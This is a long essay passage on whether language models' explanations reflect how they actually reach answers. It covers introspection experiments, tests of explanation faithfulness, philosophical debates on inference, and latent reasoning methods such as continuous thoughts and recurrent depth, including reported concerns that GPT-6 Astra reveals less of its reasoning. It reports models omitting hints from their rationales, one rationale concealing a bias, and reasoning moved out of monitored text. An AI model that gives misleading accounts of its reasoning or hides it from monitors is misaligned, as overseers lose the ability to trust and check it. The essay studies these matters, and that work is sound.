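Song and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences with its answer when asked which sentence was better. The two often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of very different models, but no better than expected from how similar the models were. They conclude that the models have no privileged access to their knowledge of which sentence is better.

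The test does not support a conclusion that strong. Suppose a model's answers reproduced its own preferences perfectly. Their correlation with a second model's preferences would equal the correlation between the two models' preferences, which is one of the measures of similarity that Song and colleagues control for. So their analysis would find no special effect of self even in a perfectly introspective model. The low agreement between the two methods is firmer evidence, since it shows that asking these models about grammar is a poor way to learn which sentences they would write.

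### Habits that nobody described to the model

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. Models trained on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure, although nothing in the prompt revealed the behaviour.

The models may have had access to their own tendencies, but training could also have taught them the self-description along with the habit. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) gives some support to the second possibility. It finds that a very small change to a model's weights can produce the effect, and that adding a single direction to the activations can reproduce it in full. If one direction makes a model both choose risky options and describe itself with words like "bold", the description can be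 true even if the model never examined its choices. The study also finds that these directions are specific to a domain, which counts against a general faculty of self-awareness.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more detailed reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary clients, each with a different kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, was always buying a condo. Each client had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and preferred whichever option had the higher total:

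score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here *o*₁ to *o*₅ are the option's values on the attributes and ω₁ to ω₅ are the weights. In an invented example, Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60, and two condos differ only in these attributes. A condo that rates 0.9 for light and 0.7 for height scores 72 − 42 = 30. One that rates 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 6 = 34, so Macbeth chooses the darker condo with the lower ceiling. The models received 50 choices like this for each client but never the weights.

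The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the same models before training, which could only guess from common sense, the correlations were .10 and −.01.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the clients and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to the highest found in people, about .80. This training also improved reports about preferences that the models already had, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. Those preferences are a weaker test because they probably follow common sense, so a model could report many of them correctly by describing what most people want.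 That strategy would work much less well for the random weights, which makes the original correlations of .54 and .50 more impressive than they look.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. As with Betley's models, these models may have acquired a tendency to report the weights when they learned to use them.

### Training models to describe their own mechanisms

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses results from interpretability experiments as the correct answers to questions about a model. In one task, the model gets a multiple-choice question with a hint, and a second model, the explainer, has to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. When the questions were about Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama model and 8.9% for Qwen without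 this training. In another task, the explainer had to predict the effect of replacing some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence. Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

The result about hints matters because models often leave hints out of their rationales. Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it would change the answer about half the time. But the trained model may not have learned how the hint affected it. It could have worked out its answer without the hint and compared the two answers, which would be another case of self-simulation.

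In a third task, an explainer model described what activates particular features in Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 as the explainer, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, a version tuned for chat scored 77.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. At least on this measure, close relatives did as well as the model itself, which fits the concern that similarity explains much of what looks like self-knowledge.

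*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses the same difficulty in people. If training makes someone's reports about her own mind more accurate, she may have gained access to a process or just become better at theorising about it. One suggestion is to use training whose content is unrelated to the process, such as a course in mindfulness meditation. Plunkett and colleagues' second test comes closest to this because its training examples concerned different clients and decisions, but they were still examples of reporting weights.

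Researchers can also put a model's computation into words without asking the model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to write. They compared activations for faithful and unfaithful chains of thought and found words that distinguished the two. In one dataset, for example, activations for faithful chains were more closely aligned with "text", "provided" and "assess". A classifier built on such differences averaged about 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, while small language models that judged the text alone averaged about 0.54.

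But Wang and colleagues took most of the activations from models that hadn't written the chains. They fed the texts, including some by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to two small open models and recorded the activations there. The classifier may therefore be detecting something about how unfaithful text reads, which would be useful to a monitor but wouldn't show how the original model reached its answer.

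### Explanations that help predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* doesn't look inside models at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who wrote it, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case that differed in at most two respects. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

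gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across five families of models, self-explanations helped more than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard this is evidence of self-knowledge, but only a little, since other families' explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit. The test also does not show whether the advantage is specific to the individual model, because it excluded explanations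 from closely related models. Song and colleagues think that comparison matters most.

Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all the predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle was a good reason to continue in both cases, so it can't be what settled the first decision.

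That example looks like concealed bias, but the wider pattern doesn't. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changing their race or sex. The researchers think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information.

### Knowing one's own competence

A model can correctly report that it gives ceiling height a weight of −60 when choosing on Macbeth's behalf, even if it didn't use that weight as a premise. Researchers can estimate such weights for anyone who chooses consistently, including someone who has never thought in terms of weights. Similarly, a rule about bead shape can predict a chick sexer's verdicts even if she doesn't reason from it.

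The model reports a disposition, namely which condos it would choose. These reports aren't rationalisations, because they changed when training changed the weights, whereas a rationalisation would sound the same whatever had produced the choice. In people we would call this kind of self-knowledge knowing one's own competence or taste, and it can be accurate even if the person knows nothing about the mechanism.

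Such a report can also give a user a reason to accept an answer. If Haiku had reported that it nearly always gets sums like 36 + 59 right, that would have been true, and a better reason to trust its answer of 95 than its description of a carry that never took place. But the model's estimate of its own reliability has to be accurate, and Plunkett and colleagues note that studies disagree about how accurate models' confidence in their own answers is.

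The same sentence can become a premise if the model writes "I care more about light than height" before choosing, because it may then be applying what it wrote. Researchers could test this by editing the sentence and checking whether the choice changes.

### Where the human comparison breaks down

People and models both explain themselves with theories they have picked up from others, and both can be skilled at things they describe badly. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate, much as describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. It also argues that many existing tests of faithfulness, which remove words from the input and compare the outputs, don't suit self-explanations.

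Shared theories should mislead models more often than people, however, because the theories are about people. A person who says she carried the one has usually learned to add that way, so the standard explanation is likely to be true of her even if she doesn't remember doing it. Haiku gave the same explanation, but it had learned to add in a different way.

Models' reports are easier to check than people's because researchers can give the same model the same question with and without a hint. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups, because a shopper who has chosen a pair of stockings can't choose again without having seen them.

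A model may also have more to go on than a person recalling a choice, who has only a memory of what they were thinking. When a user asks a model how it got an answer, it can still draw on the intermediate results from the passes that produced the answer. But it may not use them to write its explanation, since ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing so.

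## Philosophical arguments over whether a model's outputs rest on reasons

Experiments show what a model does, but whether it ever answers for a reason is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers disagree sharply about the answer. They often agree about how models behave but not about what knowledge, reasoning or inference requires. Writing out each argument's premises helps show which premises an experiment could test.

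### One cause behind many answers

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if, for example, it looks up the entry "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to fit the rule. For example, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both a rule about pointy ears and one about slitted pupils, whichever feature it uses.

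W. V. Quine had raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's theory that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. If many sets of rules fit what people say, and nobody consults any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the right one. Davies answers that tacit knowledge requires a causal common factor, meaning a single component at work in all the relevant cases. Suppose a network writes "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and also after "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It may have memorised each prompt separately, or one component may be at work in both cases. The network could have tacit knowledge of where the tower is only if it has that shared component.

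Budding's argument is then:

1. A system has tacit knowledge of a fact if its inputs and outputs have meaning, inputs about that fact share some property, and this property engages a common factor that produces the matching outputs.
2. Some language models meet these conditions.
3. So some language models have tacit knowledge.

Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the condition that requires a shared property. The word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is common to both. Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this similarity can be enough for the same component to process related inputs.

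Researchers can test for a common factor by changing the component they suspect. If that component underlies a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, all of those answers should change, while answers about the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same. Budding relies on a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit generally carried over to paraphrases of the prompt and left most unrelated answers unchanged.

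But Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits worked about as well in other places, including ones where Meng's method hadn't located the fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a component *can* control the answers about the tower, but not that it normally does. Budding acknowledges this and suggests the model may store a fact across several layers. That may be true, but Davies's condition gets easier to meet as more redundant places are counted as a single factor.

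Even a clear common factor wouldn't show that a model reasons from the fact, because skills have common factors too. Haiku uses the same feature to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 in plain sums and when working out the dates of journal volumes, and its addition is one of the best examples of the competence reading. Budding mentions a related doubt about calling such states knowledge. People can use a belief for many purposes, but tacit knowledge of grammar is useful for little besides forming and understanding sentences.

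One of Budding's examples is stronger evidence of reasoning from premises than the paraphrases are. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it. To write this, the model had to combine the tower's new location with another fact about Berlin, which is how premises are used in reasoning. A better test of whether models use facts as premises would count how many such consequences of an edit appear in their outputs.

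### Stored knowledge as a basis for answers

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots know things, since they often answer correctly, but argues that they don't base what they say on this knowledge. Broersen attributes the disconnect to the core technique used to train language models and expects no improvement from more data or more training. This argument comes close to denying that the basing relation ever holds in a chatbot.

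On a causal account of that relation, the editing experiment counts against Broersen, because changing what GPT-J had stored about the tower changed what it wrote. Broersen could insist on a stricter relation, since a cause of an answer isn't always the reason for it, as in the examples of the juror and the film about a safe-cracker. But that stricter relation would also have to hold when people name the capital of France without thinking.

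The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge" and possibly also the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They argue that a model's appropriate outputs are evidence that it has inferred the structure of a task, and that this structure may reflect causes and objects in the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson object in *LLMs don't know anything* that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. A weather simulation, for example, contains a lot of information about storms, but nobody thinks it knows that it's going to rain.

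The claim about structure is easier to test than the claim about agents. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) build on Yildirim and Paul's work to define a minimal world model as an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the system relies on to succeed. Their best example is a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they flipped a square in that representation, the network produced a move that would be legal on the altered board.

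So the encoded board is something like a premise for the next move. But later research found that the network computes the board state with many local rules, some of which conflict, and there is no evidence that it simulates future moves. None of this rebuts Goddu and colleagues' argument, because a simulation could contain an accurate board without being an agent.

### Commitments and withdrawals

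Followers of Brandom think that giving a reason means taking on a commitment, which the speaker must defend or withdraw if it clashes with something else she accepts. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for reasons inside the network. If language models can't take on commitments, then even their sensible-looking explanations aren't reasons on this view.

With this in mind, *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) examines a November 2025 conversation in which Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude wrote that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", and that they carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that regulation is better than a ban.

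Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, pointing out that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice is weaker if companies design these products to exploit loneliness, yet Claude did not revise that appeal in its second answer.

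The last prompt stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described, weaken the premise that adults are making informed choices, and make prohibition "more defensible". But it mostly treated the evidence as hypothetical and never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. In Muhammad's view, Claude described how a rational person would change her mind but didn't fully change its own position.

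The test is one conversation of three prompts, and Muhammad admits that it is narrow. It also isn't clear that Claude failed it. A doctor who heard about unnamed studies from a stranger might also say only what would follow if the studies were right. A fairer test would use a mistake that the model could verify. R1 passed a similar test when it noticed that a question was about Python 3 and dropped an answer that was right only for Python 2.

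People also hedge, forget what they said and fail to notice contradictions. Muhammad replies that their lapses happen within a practice that can correct them, because someone can later remind the speaker of what they said and hold them to it. On Muhammad's view, nothing binds Claude in this way, and readers supply the continuity between its answers. This is only partly right, because Claude's earlier answers stay in its input within a conversation, and a user can quote them back to it. Continuity between conversations depends on whether the developer gives the model some kind of memory.

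Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends a version of the argument that would still stand even if models had memory. The article it comments on holds that a speaker follows norms, while a model only conforms to patterns. Adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas developers who correct a model adjust statistics about which words tend to follow which. A model could therefore write exactly what a person would write and still only simulate assertion. Sambrotta suggests calling its outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they look like assertions but no agent takes responsibility for them.

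The point about statistics is weak. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from a model's training in token prediction that it does nothing else. The Othello network came to represent the board while learning to predict moves.

The point about responsibility is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on what is inside the network. If only participants in the practice can make claims, then "17 × 20 = 340" isn't a premise when a model writes it, because it isn't a claim. Like the parrot that says "That's red", the model would have at most a reliable skill. The premise reading would then be false by definition, leaving only the competence reading. But some models would still use the 340 they had written while others ignored it, and a user who wanted to predict their mistakes would still need to know which models used it.

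### Reasoning as imitated behaviour

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take nearly the opposite view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity.
2. Reasoning models do this by imitating people who think out loud, and by testing and correcting what they have written.
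3. They do it without understanding the subject.
4. So some reasoning requires no understanding, and simulated reasoning is reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie compare models' reasoning to knowing how. People often learn to solve problems by copying others, and they use shortcuts without understanding the principles behind them. Kempt and Lavie accept that the models' reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. At one point they even accept that a system working with probabilities can't produce sound deductions, but they didn't need to concede this, because models now write valid proofs.

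They also consider whether the text might put into words a corresponding process inside the network, much as the modified premise reading suggests. They find this implausible in many cases, because the model would have to map its own computations accurately onto logical notions. On their account, the reasoning is mainly in what the model writes and how it builds on that text.

Their claim that reasoning can be "purely behavioral" is open to objection. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table of possible exchanges. It behaves as if it were reasoning, but few people would say that it reasons. Millière and Buckner point out that real language models don't work like this, since they produce new text and can memorise only so much. But R1's answer about the "New World Order" raises a similar problem, because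 it reads just like reasoning that made a difference, although the probe's confidence never changed.

Kempt and Lavie could exclude both cases with their second premise, that the model gains information from its own text. Researchers can test this causal claim by editing the text. The results suggest that it holds more often on hard problems than on easy ones, so the argument covers only some of what reasoning models write.

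Another part of the second premise, that models succeed by *imitating* human reasoning, is less certain. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models can perform better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. In those cases, the improvement didn't come from closely imitating how a person thinks a problem through.

### Explanations that only look inferred

The wet lawn is a standard example of abduction, which is inference from an observation to something that would explain it. Someone comes home, sees that the lawn is wet and supposes that it rained. Inference to the best explanation adds a comparison with rival explanations, such as a sprinkler. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to reason in this way:

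1. Someone who infers an explanation has to consider whether it is true.
2. A model has no concept of truth, and only continues a text in a probable way using associations it has learned.
3. Its text resembles abduction because much of its training data came from people who were reasoning abductively.
4. So the model produces the appearance of abduction without the inference.

In one example from Floridi and colleagues, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then says that "based on your description" the battery is most likely, although the user has described almost nothing. Floridi and colleagues think the model has simply learned that people end such answers this way. That is plausible, but the example is hypothetical, so it illustrates their view but is not evidence for it.

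They also apply a lower standard to other programs. They accept that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates with probabilities, effectively infers the best explanation of a patient's symptoms when it finds the most probable hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The first factor on the right is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and the second is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak battery has a prior probability of 0.10 and would keep the car from starting 60% of the time. Thick oil has a prior probability of 0.20 but would keep it from starting only 5% of the time. The products are 0.06 and 0.01, so a weak battery is six times as probable as thick oil.

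The program that calculates this doesn't understand cars either. If it can infer the best explanation, then a lack of understanding doesn't prevent a language model from doing so. Floridi and colleagues can still object that the program assigns probabilities to hypotheses, while the language model assigns them to words. But a model that outputs words may still represent hypotheses internally, and assuming otherwise would be the redescription fallacy.

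Haiku's diagnosis of preeclampsia suggests that at least one model did represent them, since suppressing the features for that condition changed its answer. This is only one traced case, and nobody tested whether the features weighed the evidence as the formula requires. But it makes the second premise doubtful, and Floridi and colleagues didn't examine any model's internals to support that premise.

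Their practical warning is better founded. A model often offers an explanation when a careful person would say she needs more information, a habit they call "over-abduction". They also note that models can fail when someone slightly changes a familiar puzzle. Millière and Buckner report such failures on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but add that content also affects people's reasoning. Both people and models are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, so errors of this kind don't show that a system can't reason.

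### How much inference requires

Boghossian's taking condition sets one of the highest standards for inference. Millière and Buckner explain that, on accounts like his, only something with attitudes such as beliefs can reason. Whether language models have such attitudes is controversial, and if they don't, then on these accounts they can't reason.

Someone who thinks a model's outputs can rest on reasons could look for an internal state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion and affects whether the model draws it. But without an account of what it means to tacitly take premises to support a conclusion, researchers wouldn't know whether they had found a case of it.

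Less demanding accounts are easier to test. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes steps that depend on their particular content from steps that work the same way for any content. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" takes a step of the first kind. Concluding *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" is a step of the second kind, because it works whatever *p* and *q* are about. The account of inference as following a rule built into the mind also requires language-like representations and a logical rule.

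In a 2025 study, Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer on programs in which one variable refers to another. A program might read "a = 7, b = a, c = b", and the network would have to give the value of c. It first relied on shallow shortcuts, then developed a method for following the chain that worked for any variables and values. The evidence is less clear for models trained on ordinary text. Another study found a general circuit for syllogisms, but what a model had learned about the world could override it when the conclusion was hard to believe.

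Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote the survey, proposed a much lower standard in 2019. He sought the minimum that counts as inference, so that his account would include animals without language. On his account, an animal can infer by recognising that situations are similar, using something like a mental map and heuristics that work well in its environment. To meet this standard, a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of its input, not just memorised input-output pairs.

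Haiku's method for 36 + 59 probably qualifies as inference by Buckner's standard, because it combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit and works for many different sums. Boghossian wouldn't call it inference, since his theory excludes unconscious processing. The two could agree about every feature in the attribution graph and still disagree about this. By Buckner's standard, a chick sexer who matches birds to types she has learned might also be inferring, so the standard leaves little contrast between inference and skill.

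The other disputes also have a part that experiments could settle and a part that depends on definitions.

| Dispute | What experiments could show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Whether one component produces all the answers about a fact | Whether such a state is knowledge |
| Commitments | Whether a model withdraws claims that someone has refuted, and stays consistent afterwards | Whether a system without responsibility can make claims |
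| Simulated reasoning | Whether the model uses what it has written | Whether reasoning requires understanding |
| Abduction | Whether internal states represent rival explanations and respond to evidence | Whether inference requires a concept of truth |
| Taking condition | Whether anything in the model represents the support between premises and conclusion | Whether that would count as taking |

A broad definition of inference doesn't make a stated rationale accurate. Even if Haiku inferred that 36 + 59 is 95, nothing in the trace suggests that it did so by carrying a 1.

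## Cases that are neither clearly inference nor clearly skill

Some answers would fit both readings or neither, even if philosophers agreed on what inference is. A model's inferences may themselves be exercises of skill. A model may also use a premise that it never writes, learn to skip steps it used to write, or reason in internal states that don't correspond to words.

### Three lines and the passes between them

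Suppose a model has to decide whether 51 is prime, and writes:

1. 51 = 3 × 17.
2. So 51 has a factor other than 1 and itself.
3. So 51 is not prime.

Suppose also that someone has edited the lines one at a time and found that each depends on the content of the one before. This is about as strong as evidence for the premise reading can get from experiments on text. But the model wrote line 3 over several forward passes, and the most important was the one that chose "not". Before that pass the line read "So 51 is", and the model could have continued with "prime". The text doesn't show how the model got from line 2 to "not".

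Someone could try to fill the gap by adding the line "A number with a factor other than 1 and itself is not prime." The model then has a rule to go with line 2, but it still needs a forward pass to apply the rule to 51. Adding "If both of those are true, 51 is not prime" as a fifth line leaves the same gap. This is the Tortoise's regress again, except that the gap has a fixed size of one forward pass through the network's layers.

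Looking inside the forward pass only postpones the problem. A trace might find an intermediate result, and perhaps an earlier one that led to it, but the network has a limited number of layers. At some point it just multiplies and adds, using weights that don't serve as premises. Ryle's conclusion about people applies here too, since any reasoner must be able to take some steps without being told how.

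Even if every step in a derivation is an exercise of skill, it does not follow that the premise reading is never true. A person who writes the same three lines also gets from each line to the next without consulting further premises, so if it did follow, nobody would ever have inferred anything. The whole derivation also need not be like its steps, just as a walk can go from Oxford to London although no single step does.

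Skill also plays different roles in lines 1 and 3. In line 1, the model recognises 51 as 3 × 17 without using premises. In line 3, it uses skill to move from one judgement to another. Only the skill in line 1 is an alternative to inference, because every inference requires skill at using premises.

The regress therefore limits the premise reading without refuting it. The reading can be true of how the lines depend on one another, but it doesn't describe how the model gets from one line to the next. The larger the steps, the more it leaves out. Boghossian thinks people can infer only in small steps, and readers expect a written derivation to use steps of that size, but a model may not need to. Qwen3.5-397B usually gets four-digit products right without written steps, so it could state such a product in one line of a derivation. That line might be a real premise for the next one, even though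 the long calculation behind it doesn't appear in the text.

Some lines of a rationale may be inferred while others express trained ability. For example, a model might write that the digits of 51 sum to 6, that 51 is therefore divisible by 3, and that 51 is therefore not prime. It could derive the second statement from the first but write the third from memory, because textbooks often use 51 as an example of a number that looks prime but isn't. Inference and trained ability are not mutually exclusive, so it is more useful to ask which lines depend on which than to classify the whole rationale as one or the other.

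### Texas, which the model never wrote

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised the completion from similar sentences in its training data.

The attribution graph showed signs of both inference and skill. On the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and both groups promoted "Austin". A shortcut edge also ran directly from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin".

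When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't the names of capitals.

The researchers then swapped the intermediate step. They identified the features for California in a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also tried swapping in places that aren't US states. Some of those swaps needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because the features for such places fit less naturally into the rest of the circuit.

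The researchers could predict the new answer from the content of the state they had inserted. This is the same kind of evidence as seeing a total rise by ten after changing a 68 to a 78 in a written calculation. The result suggests that Haiku represented an intermediate conclusion and used it as a premise, although the word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

If Haiku later explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would be accurate but would leave out the shortcut. The premise reading, in its modified form, would be right about one route and the competence reading about the other. Both routes add to the same total, so the answer may rest mostly on Texas and partly on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The swap, which suppressed Texas and added California, doesn't reveal the proportions because it may have overpowered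 a shortcut that matters more in ordinary use. It therefore makes more sense here to ask how much of the answer's basis a reason provides than to ask, as philosophers usually do of beliefs, whether the reason is the basis.

"Texas" is also only a name, while a premise is a claim. The features act as the claim "the state in question is Texas" because of their place in the computation, and the link from Dallas to Texas is stored in the weights. So what a philosopher would write as one premise is split between active features and a stored connection. This hardly disqualifies it as a premise, since a person who answers "Austin" at once may also have thought only of Texas, without telling herself that Dallas is there.

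The distinction fails in this case because, under it, everything inside a forward pass counts as skill and only the text can contain premises. Haiku's trained ability works partly by using the reason it would give.

### Multiplication without the working

In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber published a way to train models to do without their written steps. They started with a model that had learned to write its working before the answer. They deleted the first few tokens of working from the training examples, trained the model some more, deleted a few more tokens, and continued until only the question and the answer were left. For 17 × 24, the text after the question would shrink roughly like this:

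- 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408
- 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408
- 340 + 68 = 408
- 408

At each stage, the model has to manage without the part that has just gone, but it can still write the rest.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, correctly multiplied two nine-digit numbers up to 99% of the time without written steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers had failed beyond four digits by four. There are about 800 quadrillion pairs of nine-digit numbers, too many for the model to have memorised their products. The method worked less well on school word problems, where Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved about half without written steps and more with them.

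In 2025, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues, including Deng and Shieber, examined a two-layer network that had learned four-digit multiplication in this way. It got every product right, while a similar network trained without the steps got less than 1% right. The successful network had learned to do much of the working internally. It multiplied pairs of digits, stored the results at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them for later digits of the answer. The researchers could also read a running total from its activations.

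Newer models can solve many problems without written steps, even when developers haven't tried to remove those steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models answer competition math problems without a chain of thought. The institute reports each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person takes on problems the model has an even chance of solving. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

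Such a model differs from a person who once calculated 17 × 24 and now just remembers that it's 408. She reached her belief by inference and has kept the conclusion without the steps. If she has forgotten ever doing the calculation, philosophers disagree about whether it is still the basis of her belief or whether memory has become a separate ground. GPT-2 had kept a method rather than a set of results, since it had never worked out most of those nine-digit products before.

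A closer comparison is a pupil who multiplies by writing out partial products for a year, then does them in her head, and eventually gives the answer without noticing any steps. Boghossian would probably say that she stopped inferring when she no longer consciously carried out the steps. But if the same partial products still lead to the answer, her method may have changed very little.

If you ask a person how she multiplied two numbers, she will probably describe the method she learned at school. She did use that method in the past, but she may or may not use it now. Haiku's claim that it carried the one can't be defended even as a description of its past, because there is no evidence that it ever added that way.

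Inference can gradually turn into skill and keep its intermediate results, so an answer can come from a practised ability that still contains most of an inference. The distinction between inference and skill fails here because it assumes a sharp boundary.

### Recurrent depth and continuous thoughts

Deng's method fits the working into a network's ordinary layers. Other designs give a model more room to reason before it has to write.

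With recurrent depth, a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with a block of layers that it can repeat any number of times. Each repetition updates an internal state:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

Here *e* is the first layers' encoding of the input, R is the repeated block, and *sᵢ* is the state after *i* repetitions. Geiping and colleagues' model has two layers before the block, four inside it and two after it, so 32 repetitions make it 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. Repeating layers lets a network do more steps in sequence, whereas filler dots give it more positions to work at. They also argue that this design can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

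After the last repetition, the model still writes an ordinary token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that hidden state doesn't build up without limit over the whole text, unlike in older recurrent networks. Further repetitions presumably also stop helping at some point, so hidden sequential reasoning has a practical limit.

Continuous latent reasoning weakens that limit. In Coconut, a method Shibo Hao and colleagues published in 2024, the model feeds the list of numbers from its top layer back in as the next input without turning it into a token. Hao and colleagues call these lists continuous thoughts. A model can produce several in a row, so a long calculation can go through many passes without generating any text.

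Hao and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 much as Deng and colleagues had, but replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts. The model solved 97% of one set of logic puzzles this way, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in words. On school word problems, it did better in words, solving 42.9% compared with 34.1% with continuous thoughts.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

Recurrent depth became news in September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth.

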